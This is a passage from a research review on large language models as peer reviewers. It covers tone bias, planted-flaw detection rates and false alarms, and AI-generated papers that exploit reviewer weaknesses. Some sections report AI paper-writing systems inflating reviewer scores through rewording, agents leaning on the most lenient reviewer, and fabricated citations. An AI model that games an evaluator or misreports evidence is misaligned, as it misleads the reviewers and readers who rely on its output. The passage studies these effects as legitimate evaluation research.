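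Their results also suggest that the null finding may not hold for every current model. Given a one-sentence prompt to write a referee report, GPT-5.5 mentioned 60% to 64% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 37% to 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 11% to 12%. Many of these errors were in equations, numbers or citations, and finding them takes different skills from finding a break in the research logic. Dycke and Gurevych make the same point about earlier studies with higher detection rates. Spotting a mistake in a well-known formula, for example, mostly takes memory, while checking whether a conclusion follows takes reasoning.

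Another objection is that a model wrote the flaws, so they may be invalid or unlike the errors people make. Human checks of other benchmarks found similar rates of valid errors, 86% in *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) and 33 of 40 in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026). Invalid flaws shrink the measured effect but cannot hide a large one. If a tenth of the flaws were invalid, a true drop of half a point would still show up as 0.45 points.

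The difference between planted and natural errors is a more serious concern. Dycke and Gurevych's claim that a system which fails this controlled test will also fail on real papers seems too strong, because real flaws can be larger and easier to see than a single altered claim. They also did not have human experts review the flawed copies, so it is unclear how far a good reviewer's score would have fallen. The drop might have been modest, since their own annotators often disagreed about the damage.

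### Changing one aspect at a time

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, damaged specific aspects of 508 accepted ICLR 2024 papers. GPT-4o made the edits and then reviewed both versions. One edit exaggerated the paper's novelty, another removed essential technical details, and a third added typos and disorganised the text. The table shows the average change in each score. The overall score runs from 1 to 10 and the others from 1 to 4.

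| Edit | Contribution | Soundness | Presentation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated novelty | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Missing technical details | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Typos and disorganised text | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

Removing technical details did not change the soundness score. It caused a statistically significant drop in the presentation score, and the researchers conclude that GPT-4o mistook a soundness problem for a presentation problem. But the drop was too small to show at two decimal places, so the more important result is that none of the scores changed much. Missing information may be especially hard to notice. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the seven that no system caught were all omissions.

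Li, Li and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether a change is small enough to ignore. They set the limit for the overall score at one point, which is generous, because even the largest average effect of tone in the experiments by Macharla Vasu and colleagues (0.78 points) would fall within it.

The results were stranger when GPT-4o was the meta-reviewer, which reads the paper, its reviews and the authors' reply and gives a final score. Damaging the paper raised this score. With a prompt based on ICLR's template, the score rose by 0.47 or 0.48 points for each of the three edits. Typos and missing methods are very different problems, so the similar increases suggest a common cause, perhaps that GPT-4o had rewritten part of every damaged paper.

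Changing a positive recommendation in a review to a strong rejection lowered GPT-4o's final score by 1.65 points with a prompt that asked only for a score, by 0.58 with the template, and by 0.01 with a prompt that asked for a separate score on each aspect. Adding false criticisms to the reviews raised the final score by 0.06 to 0.42 points, and making the authors' reply hostile or incomplete raised it by 0.07 to 0.17. The reviewer's verdict seems to have affected the score more than the truth of the criticisms did, although the large difference between prompts makes any single figure unreliable.

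### Flaws and tone compared

These results look worse next to the effects of presentation. For the six models Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested, the score shift between confident and hedged papers works out to about 0.1 to 0.7 times the typical random difference between two reviews. For planted flaws, z ranged from 0.02 to 0.13.

The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, z averages three measures, and the hedged papers were an extreme case. The direction is still clear, since Yang and colleagues raised scores by 1.21 points through presentation alone, which is at least four times the standard deviation of repeated scores for the same paper (0.10 to 0.28).

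The models' tendency to give most papers similar scores cannot fully explain why planted flaws have so little effect. From the text alone, Alharbi's models gave clearly rejected and clearly accepted papers almost the same average score (7.0 to 7.2), and a single error would hardly change scores that vary so little. But Qwen3 VL, which also gave nearly every paper a high score, still responded to tone.

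To compare the effects of flaws and tone directly, researchers could write each paper in four versions, sound or flawed and confident or hedged, and have the same models score all of them. If the flawed, confident version regularly scored above the sound, hedged one, authors would raise their scores more by changing their wording than by correcting their reasoning. The harmless edits would still be needed to show how much scores move when neither tone nor reasoning changes.

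## Whether models find a flaw when asked to look for one

Dycke and Gurevych found that planted flaws barely change a model's review. This may be because the model can't recognise a flaw in an argument, or because it can but doesn't look for one when the prompt asks for a general review. Asking the model only to find errors helps to separate these explanations.

In 2023, Liu and Shah planted one error in each of 13 computer science papers. According to *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 struggled to find the errors when asked to review the papers but did better when asked specifically for errors. A survey, *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), reports that it found seven. The two models that Alharbi tested also caught more errors when the prompt told them to check claims against results.

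### Errors that break a central claim

Xi and colleagues ran a much larger test of directed search, using papers accepted to ICML 2025. GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro listed each paper's main claims and then edited the text to undermine one of them. One paper studied reviewers who collude to get assigned each other's submissions. Its formula doubled a reviewer's matching score for a submission the reviewer had bid on. The altered formula added only 0.1 to the score, too little to support the paper's claim that colluders can get up to 30% of the submissions they want.

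The model that planted each error then tried to find it, and the researchers discarded the errors it found. This left 713 paper-error pairs. Human annotators checked 118 of the planted errors and judged 110 valid.

Five models received the altered papers as PDFs and returned up to ten passages that might contain an error, most serious first. A passage was a hit if it was similar enough to any passage affected by the planted error. The researchers measured similarity as

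1 − (word changes needed to turn one passage into the other) / (words in the longer passage),

and required a value above 0.5. A 20-word passage that differs from the right one by six words would score 0.7. A passage also counted if a language model judged that it matched. The table shows how often at least one of a model's first 1, 3, 6 or 10 passages was a hit.

| Model | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
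| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 30.0% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 28.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 21.5% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 20.1% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.4% | 19.8% |

A hit shows only that the model pointed to the right place, and it may not have understood the error. For the collusion paper, the passages counted as correct included the abstract's sentence about the 30% figure, so a model that quoted this sentence for an unrelated reason would have scored a hit. This may be uncommon, since the automatic scoring matched human judgement in 246 of 253 cases.

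Guessing would also produce some hits. If a paper has 400 passages and five of them count as correct, one random guess would succeed 1.25% of the time, and at least one of ten guesses would succeed about 12% of the time. GPT-5's rates are well above these, but a model that just quoted a paper's boldest claims would probably beat random guessing too. Running the same prompt on the unaltered papers would give a fairer baseline.

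The last column partly reflects how many guesses each model made. GPT-5 and DeepSeek typically returned nine passages, Claude and Grok four or five, and Gemini four. With three guesses each, the models' scores were much closer. GPT-5 was still gaining about two percentage points per guess at the end of its list, so a longer list would probably have found more errors. But someone has to check every passage, and GPT-5 already returned about 22 passages for every paper in which it found an error.

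These rates also understate what the models can do, because the researchers had removed the errors that were easiest to find. In the last filtering step, GPT-5 found 726 of the 1,358 errors it had planted (53%), and Gemini found 1,411 of 2,971 (47%). The models were told that someone had broken a claim, which gave them some help. GPT-5 later found 30.9% of its own errors that it had missed the first time. The later scoring was more lenient, but some of the difference is probably chance, so searching a paper twice should find more errors than searching it once.

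### Errors that authors made themselves

Planted errors may differ from real ones. *Beyond Imitation* reports that every reviewing system it tested did worse on real mistakes than on planted contradictions. Human raters found that 34% of a sample of 50 of these contradictions did not fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences, which may have made them easier to spot.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 91 real errors in 83 papers from ten fields. The papers all date from 2024 or later and came from a collection of withdrawn preprints and from PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published work. The researchers kept only errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged, of which 59 led to corrections and 32 to retractions.

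Ten models had to list every error in each paper, with its location. An answer counted only if it gave the right location and another model classified it as describing the known error there. The researchers measured recall, the share of known errors that a model found, and precision, the share of its reported errors that were known errors. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Errors found at least once in four runs |
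|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 21.1% | 6.1% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.1% | 3.1% | 25.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 6.0% | 3.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.0% | 2.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

The two rates for o3 imply that it reported about 315 errors, nearly four per paper, of which 19 were on the list. Over four runs, it found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures.

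Newer models do better on at least some of these errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 29 equation and proof errors from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. The model found 55.2% on its own and 89.7% as part of a four-stage system. However, o3 was already best at this kind of error, and a 2026 model may have seen the withdrawal notices during training. These percentages also don't show how many false alarms there were.

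### Mistakes in published AI papers

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, looked for errors that nobody had reported. One GPT-5 call searched a paper for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or tables that contradict the text, and a second call removed those it judged to be false alarms. Across 2,500 papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and the journal TMLR, the system reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. The average for NeurIPS rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices don't seem to explain the increase, because the average also rose when the system was given only the first ten pages.

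To measure precision, the researchers checked all 316 mistakes the system reported in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). The false alarms often came from unusual notation or faulty text recognition, which in one case dropped a square root from a formula. To measure recall, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the system found 60.0% of them.

Precision was therefore 83.2% in one study and 6.1% in the other. The model and the second check probably explain part of the gap, but the studies also counted errors differently. SPOT counted any reported error that was not on its list as false, even if it was a genuine misprint. Son and colleagues defended this rule by having experts examine two papers. The experts found only one genuine error missing from the list, a wrong unit. Two papers are too few to show that such omissions are rare, and if most papers contain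 several small mistakes, SPOT understates how often the models are right.

Bianchi and colleagues counted any real mistake, however small, so their figure is little help in judging whether a paper should be rejected. Human checkers considered 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes potentially substantive. The system labelled 76 that way, including 62 of the checkers' 86. These proportions may not hold for papers in general, because the researchers chose the 60 papers from those with at least one mistake that the system had labelled substantive. They also did the checking themselves, knowing that each mistake had come from their own system.

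### False alarms when fatal flaws are rare

False alarms matter more when few papers have a fatal flaw. Take a conference with 1,000 submissions, 50 of them fatally flawed, and a checker that catches 60% of the flawed papers but also raises an alarm on 10% of the sound ones. It correctly flags 30 papers and wrongly flags 95, so only 24% of its alarms are right. In general,

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p)),

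where r is recall, p is the share of papers with a fatal flaw, and f is the share of sound papers that get a false alarm. If 300 of the 1,000 papers were flawed, the same checker would be right 72% of the time. With only 50 flawed papers, it would need a false-alarm rate below about 0.8% for 80% of its alarms to be right.

A benchmark in which every paper contains an error cannot measure false alarms, because it has no sound papers. Litvak lists the lack of such a measure as a limitation of his own test.

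In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three open-weight models flagged most published articles as containing "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B flagged almost all of them, so its flags would give an editor almost no information about a particular paper. A spot check of the models' claims found that some were wrong, some were right but trivial and some were plausible.

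Stronger models do better. Zubeldia and colleagues had a panel judge the criticisms that reviewing systems made of 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers with no planted errors. For most systems, the panel judged less than 10% of criticisms clearly false. Mathematical criticisms were much less reliable. The panel judged 30% of them false for the astrophysics papers and 67% for the machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of general criticisms. This is a problem when models are asked to look for flaws, because mathematical errors are also the kind that models such as o3 find most often.

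Even a low rate of false criticisms can add up. GPT-5.5 made 131 criticisms of the 15 machine-learning papers, and 12 were clearly false, nearly one per paper. A more structured prompt reduced the false criticisms to nine, but it also reduced the total to 69, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

The best evidence for AI reviews in practice comes from the AAAI pilot. Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and the senior members who oversee them. Respondents rated individual reviews on nine criteria, from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better than human ones on six, with the largest advantages for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points nobody had considered (0.61). They did worse on the other three, as respondents thought them more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors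 (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

The survey measured opinions, and nobody checked whether the errors that the AI reviews identified were real. Taking part was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews came from the AI. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, so the overall averages partly compare different groups of people. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

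About 47% of committee members agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said that it had changed their view of the paper.

The researchers also tested the system on 783 errors planted in papers from the previous year's conference. The table compares a single general reviewing prompt, the system's stage for each kind of error, and the final review compiled from all its stages.

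| Kind of error | Single prompt | Dedicated stage | Final review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 53% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 61% | 64% |

The dedicated stages helped most with story and significance, and least with correctness, where the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.058). A general review may already cover correctness. The stages changed more than the instructions, since some could run code or search the web, and each could use the results of earlier ones. The test measured only recall, and a system that writes more criticisms has more chances to name the planted error.

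### Open reviews and directed searches

Models found more errors with directed prompts than with general ones in all three studies that tried both on the same papers (Liu and Shah's, Alharbi's and the AAAI team's). LLM reviewers could therefore have found some of the flaws they miss. In *PRAIB*, Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) also found that five models' general reviews often overlooked weaknesses that human reviewers had noted, although the models' reviews were longer.

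Inattention only partly explains the missed errors, because models also missed many when asked to search for them. GPT-5's 39.1% is not directly comparable with Dycke and Gurevych's null result, because they tested older or smaller models on different errors and measured changes in the review, not whether it pointed to the right passage. The gap between asking for a search and asking for a review may also be closing, since GPT-5.5 mentioned most of the errors planted by Zubeldia and colleagues when asked only for a referee report.

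It is still unclear whether finding a flaw would change the score, because none of these directed searches ended in one. A system can also find a flaw and then drop it before scoring. In the AAAI system, the stage devoted to significance caught 53% of those errors, but only 45% appeared in the final review.

A directed prompt may also lead a model to report errors that aren't there, because it implies there is something to find. A general reviewer that leaves out its doubtful objections will miss some real flaws but raise fewer false alarms. To find out which approach serves a conference better, researchers would have to run both on the same mix of sound and flawed papers and ask for a score each time.

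## Why generated papers are likely to exploit these weaknesses

LLM reviewers respond to tone and miss many flaws regardless of who wrote the paper. Generated papers may benefit more than others, for four reasons. Language models write fluent, well-organised prose whether or not the research is sound, so polish is no longer evidence of quality. Reviewing models may also give higher scores to the style that writing models produce. A system can easily generate many versions of a paper, and if it keeps whichever version its own reviewer scores highest, it will favour good presentation even if nobody intends it to. Finally, generated research is often weak, so good presentation has more flaws to hide.

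Researchers have found that polish is becoming a less reliable sign of a paper's quality, though mostly in papers that people wrote with an LLM's help. Several studies also document weak research in generated papers. The evidence that the models writing and reviewing papers favor the same kinds of writing is mixed. The idea that generation systems select for presentation is mainly an inference from how they work.

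### Polish as a sign of quality

In an invented example, a reviewer receives 100 sound papers and 100 unsound ones. Before authors had language models, 80 of the sound papers and 40 of the unsound ones were polished, perhaps because careful researchers also tend to write carefully. Once every author uses a model, 95 papers in each group are polished.

| | Polished sound papers | Polished unsound papers | Chance that a polished paper is sound | Chance that an unpolished paper is sound |
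|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before language models | 80 | 40 | 67% | 25% |
| After language models | 95 | 95 | 50% | 50% |

Polish multiplies the odds that a paper is sound by

(share of sound papers that are polished) / (share of unsound papers that are polished).

In the example this ratio falls from 2 to 1, so polish no longer changes the odds. A reviewer that still used the old ratio would give nearly every paper a 67% chance of being sound. Human reviewers can notice the change and adjust, but an LLM reviewer that learned the old relationship from earlier papers and reviews will probably keep applying it until someone changes the model or its instructions. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) makes a similar argument about human reviewers, who could once take a rough draft as a hint of how much work lay behind it.

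In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used word frequencies in abstracts to identify LLM-assisted manuscripts among 2.1 million preprints. They measured the complexity of the writing by sentence length and syllables per word, and checked which preprints posted from 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of LLM assistance, but with a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 followed the same pattern.

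The reversal goes further than the invented example, where polish only becomes uninformative. One possible explanation is that authors with weaker results use models to write more of the text, which makes the wording more complex. The researchers do not claim to have identified a cause, and their data predate current models. Complex prose is also not the same as polished prose, since a polished paper can use short sentences.

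Human reviewers may already have adjusted. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (Zheng, 2026) measures how often the abstracts of 32,638 ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2025 used long non-technical words. It compares the human scores with LLM reviews of the same conferences' papers, all generated in early 2025 with one prompt. Because the LLM reviewer stayed the same, any change in its response to long words would have to come from the papers.

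The table shows how many standard deviations higher a paper scored when its vocabulary was at the 90th percentile of complexity instead of the median.

| Reviewer | 2018–2020 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.075 | 0.002 |
| Unchanging LLM reviewer | 0.109 | 0.094 |

The human reviewers' preference disappeared, while the LLM reviewer's mostly remained. Some human reviewers in the later years were using LLMs, which would make the two groups look more alike, so the true gap may be larger.

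These are correlations, however, and fairly small ones. In controlled rewrites, more sophisticated English barely changed LLM reviewers' scores, so the LLM reviewer may be responding to something that goes with elaborate vocabulary, such as the topic. Zheng also notes that human reviewers' preference for long words was already near zero at ICLR 2023, whose papers predate ChatGPT's release, so the spread of machine-written prose can't be the whole reason that preference disappeared.

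*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), an analysis of 69,209 health informatics articles, concludes that LLM assistance is not simply a marker of lower-quality scholarship. This is compatible with the argument that polish no longer indicates good research, which does not imply that polished or LLM-assisted papers are worse than others.

### A taste that writer and reviewer share

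Generated papers have an advantage if a reviewing model gives higher scores to model-written prose. In the simulated conference, LLM reviewers scored machine-written papers above human-written ones, but most of the apparent self-preference in other studies disappeared under tighter controls. Papers also become more alike when models rewrite them, so a single reviewer bias could favour a large share of submissions.

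Agents4Science, a 2025 conference that required an AI system as first author, offers the clearest look at how LLM reviewers judge generated papers. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that the conference received 253 complete submissions. Three LLM reviewers scored each one from 1 to 6. Human experts, who did not see the LLM reviews, then reviewed the 79 papers that averaged at least 4, and the organisers accepted 48.

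| LLM reviewer | Average score, all submissions | Average distance from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

GPT models were the most common AI authors of the accepted papers, yet GPT-5 was the harshest reviewer. This is evidence against a strong preference for text from its own model family, although GPT-5 may be strict with all papers. Gemini's average score was high enough to meet the conference's own threshold. Its review described one paper as "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that only favourable results had been reported. The 79 papers had qualified through high LLM scores, so some overrating was expected, but this doesn't explain why Gemini's scores were so much further from the human scores than those of the other two models.

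Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Science or Slop?*, compared generated papers with human-written ones. They took 247 papers from Agents4Science and 143 from the automated system FARS, and matched each with a human-written paper of the same type, on a similar problem, from a leading venue. The best AI reviewer they tested ranked the human-written paper higher in 68.5% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

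This result is the opposite of the one from the simulated conference, where the human-written papers were ordinary submissions and the machine-written ones reported invented results. When the human-written papers came from leading venues, any bias toward machine-written prose was too weak to outweigh the difference in quality, at least for the best reviewer.

But 68.5% is not very good for pairs like these. Oh and colleagues picked out the generated paper in 85.9% of pairs by combining six simple counts of how well the parts of a paper connect, such as how many figures no other section mentions, or how many claims in the introduction have nothing leading up to them. The comparison is slightly unfair to the reviewers, because their task is to judge quality and a few generated papers may be better than their matches.

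Writer and reviewer may also share mistaken beliefs. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, examines this with a mathematical model and no data. Some papers on a question come from independent researchers, each right with probability q, and the rest repeat one AI's answer. An AI referee accepts every paper that agrees with that answer and accepts a dissenting paper only with probability r. When the AI is wrong, the published majority is still right if the share of papers that repeat its answer is below

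1 − 1 / (q(1 + r)).

With q = 0.8, this limit is 37.5% if the referee treats dissent fairly (r = 1) and about 17% if it accepts half of the dissenting papers (r = 0.5). Below r = 0.25, the published majority is wrong even if nobody copies the AI. Real referees do not judge only by agreement, and it is unknown how often models reject correct papers for contradicting them. Still, the model shows that an AI reviewer could favour AI-written papers even if it has no preference for their style.

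### Selection by an internal reviewer

Automated paper-writing systems have included reviewers from early on. The system introduced in *The AI Scientist* (2024) used a reviewer based on GPT-4o for a first assessment of the papers it generated. Later systems use reviewers in different ways. The table draws on the systems' own papers and on the account of earlier work in *AppliedScientist*.

| System | What the system does with its reviewer's output |
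|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, first version | Scores each finished paper and stores the result for later rounds of research |
| The AI Scientist, second version | Uses a model's comments on figures to improve them |
| CycleResearcher | Uses scores to label better and worse papers, which train the writing model |
| *APRES* | Scores every revision and sends the best-scoring version into the next round |
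| *AppliedScientist* | Uses a new review after each round to guide the next revision |
| *Paper Pilot* | Treats comments as advice, which the manuscript's owner can overrule |

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that such systems often check their own work. It argues that a biased reviewer can't have the final say on a paper unless something else checks its verdicts. *Paper Pilot* goes furthest in limiting the reviewer's role, since its LLM reviewer cannot approve a paper's scientific validity or release.

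Selection can reward presentation even if no part of the system aims to. In an invented example, a system writes ten versions of a paper from the same results and keeps the one that its reviewer scores highest. Differences in wording move the scores with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and random variation in the reviews adds a standard deviation of 0.5. Together these give a standard deviation of

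√(0.3² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.58.

If the scores are normally distributed, the best of ten is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning version scores about 0.9 points higher than a typical one, even though all ten report the same research. The gain divides in proportion to the two variances (0.09 and 0.25), so about 0.24 points come from wording and 0.66 from luck. Reviewing the winner again with the same model would remove the luck but not the effect of wording.

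When the versions also differ in their experiments, selection can favour better research too, but how much depends on how closely the reviewer's scores follow research quality. The link was weak for the first AI Scientist, whose reviewer's scores on 500 ICLR 2022 papers had a correlation of 0.18 with the average human score. The correlation between two human reviewers of the same paper was even lower, at 0.14, so people would also be a noisy basis for selection, but a conference does not ask one person to choose among ten versions of one paper.

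No study covered here has tested selection by comparing the version a system's reviewer picked with one picked at random. The closest evidence comes from Baumann and colleagues, who had a model rewrite papers automatically using the AI reviewer's score and comments, which it would also get from an internal reviewer. Scores rose without new experiments.

Oh and colleagues found a similar problem with their own measures. When they prompted a model to revise papers with those measures in mind, the papers' scores rose but their reasoning did not change. Any score that a writing model can aim for, even a good one, may be open to the same shortcut.

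*AppliedScientist* gives a more favourable example, because its system can run new experiments as well as edit text. Over five rounds, the system revised 30 ICLR papers that reviewers had rejected or found borderline. Scores rose steadily from both its own reviewer and a separate AI reviewer that had no part in the revisions. The gains are therefore less likely to be peculiar to one model, but the separate reviewer is also an LLM and could reward the same wording. The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing baselines, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the papers' ideas, so repeated reviewing did little for papers whose main problem was a lack of novelty or importance.

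When papers are easier to write, outside readers also check a smaller share of them. In Kuhle's model, readers have a fixed amount of attention, and authors write more papers as writing gets easier. Readers still verify the same number of papers, so the share verified falls towards zero, and readers end up trusting well-known authors and ignoring the rest. If AI reduces the effort of checking faster than the effort of writing, the model predicts the opposite.

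### Weak research in generated papers

The most detailed evidence about the research itself is from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. For each of two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions, they gave the central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs, and had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The original authors then reviewed the results.

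| Criterion | Paper on model personas | Paper on detecting changes in tabular data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both reviewers rejected the papers. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to their own computing setup, and the reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, synthetic or hand-picked data and gave up on them too early. One agent tried a few signals for detecting changes in data, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

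Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the same questions themselves. The researchers acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced most of the same failures. The researchers plan further tests with newer models, and the result may not hold for those.

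These papers also show that generated prose is not always polished. One reviewer called the writing "dense and heavily hedged", even after the researchers had asked the agents for a more readable version. The agents had added caveats in response to criticism from AI reviewers. LLM reviewers tend to mark down heavy hedging, so adding caveats this way could lower a generated paper's score.

The AI reviews did not lead the agents to exaggerate either. An agent's own reviewer never accepted its paper in about fifteen rounds of revision, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant sign that the agents had misrepresented results to get a better review. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence did not support them. However, they gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewers, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited its verdict in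 their final reports. Choosing among reviewers could have much the same effect as choosing among versions. The agents' own reviewers were also more generous than the human experts, mostly giving a weak reject where the experts gave a clear one. The test included no good paper, so it cannot show whether these reviewers recognised weak research or would have rejected any paper.

Agents4Science provides a larger sample, but its papers were checked less thoroughly. An automated search for every reference in the 253 submissions flagged at least one as possibly invented in 56% of them. Some flagged references may be real but hard to find online. Authors also reported that the models claimed significance for findings with weak evidence. Papers in which AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions and 14.9% of accepted papers, though a gap of this size could be due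 to chance. The LLM reviewers did catch some serious problems. For example, all three noticed that one paper's abstract contradicted its contents.

Invented references have also reached leading conferences. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection tools, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found 100 fabricated citations in 53 of them, or about 1%. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed these citations. Each of the 53 papers had passed three to five expert reviewers. The true number may be higher, since GPTZero did not scan every paper.

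These 53 papers were not necessarily generated by models. Most (92%) had only one or two fabricated citations, which could come from an author who used a model to tidy a reference list. Ansari also found one of the invented references in an early version of an unrelated paper, so some may be copies of older mistakes. A false reference also does not make a paper's experiments wrong. But these cases show that human reviewers often miss errors that are easy to check, so papers with invented references can get through review even without an LLM reviewer.

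LLM reviewers may also fail to act on problems they do notice. In Jiang, Feng and colleagues' *BadScientist* (2025), LLM reviewers often flagged integrity problems in fabricated papers but still recommended acceptance. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test of the first AI Scientist, found that its reviewer raised valid concerns about generated papers but overlooked missing sections and flawed results. The reviewer also rejected nine out of ten other papers, including four that human reviewers had accepted.

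## Removing style before review and checking claims against evidence

A remedy for these weaknesses has to make scores depend more on what a paper shows and less on how it reads. Stricter reviewing is not enough, because a strict reviewer can reject good papers along with bad ones.

### A test with two parts

Any remedy must keep scores the same when only a paper's presentation changes, and lower them when someone plants a real flaw in it. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. For example, a reviewer that gives every paper a 5 is unaffected by confident wording, but it also misses every flaw. The table shows invented average scores from four reviewers of the same papers.

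| Reviewer | Original | Confident rewrite | Flawed copy | Ignores presentation | Reacts to flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every paper a 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | Yes | No |
| Attentive but easily impressed | 5.0 | 5.6 | 4.0 | No | Yes |
| Inattentive and easily impressed | 5.0 | 5.6 | 5.0 | No | No |
| Reviewer with a working remedy | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | Yes | Yes |

Macharla Vasu and colleagues recommend testing LLM reviewers on several kinds of content-preserving rewrite and examining the arguments in the reviews as well as the scores. These tests, like the deployment requirements that Baumann and colleagues propose, cover only sensitivity to presentation. Dycke and Gurevych use planted flaws and harmless edits to test the other requirement, sensitivity to substance. No study covered here has applied both kinds of test to the same remedy.

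"Stay put" needs a definition, because a shift may fail to reach statistical significance only because the study was too small. An equivalence test avoids this problem by requiring researchers to choose a margin in advance and show that the true shift lies inside it. With a margin of 0.1 points and a reviewer whose repeated scores have a standard deviation of half a point, a study would need about 430 papers to have an 80% chance of showing this, even if the true shift were zero.

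A common convention sets the margin for a negligible shift at a fifth of the standard deviation of the differences, which favours noisy reviewers. Gemini 3.5 Flash would get a margin of about 0.35 points, so its 0.22-point shift between hedged and confident papers could count as negligible. GPT-5.5 would get a margin of about 0.14 points and fail the test with a smaller shift of 0.14 points. A fixed margin in points is fairer. The test should also use scores as well as decisions, since Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL rarely flipped a decision but still scored confident papers higher.

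Rescaling the scores does not remove the effect of style. Macharla Vasu and colleagues converted Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores into probabilities of acceptance, which were somewhat more accurate than always guessing 50% (a mean squared error of 0.215 against 0.250). But the probability rises with the score, so the version of a paper that scored higher still gets the higher probability. A strict prompt that lowered every score by the same amount would also leave the gaps between versions unchanged.

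### Restating papers in a neutral form

Normalising means having a model restate every paper in the same plain style before the reviewer sees it. The restatement could be a full paper in neutral prose, or only a list of claims with the evidence for each. Deleting the authors' names does something similar for signs of standing, but leaves the wording alone. An invented passage shows the two forms:

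| Form | Text the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Original | Our powerful method clearly slashes memory use by 40% with no loss of accuracy, opening the door to language models on any phone. |
| Neutral prose | The method reduces memory use by 40% without lowering accuracy. It could allow language models to run on any phone. |
| Claim list | (1) Memory use falls by 40%. Evidence: results table, one model. (2) Accuracy does not fall. Evidence: results table, three benchmarks. (3) Language models can run on any phone. Evidence: none. |

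The claim list removes the boosters and shows that nothing supports the third claim. A reviewer that sees only the list cannot respond to the prose.

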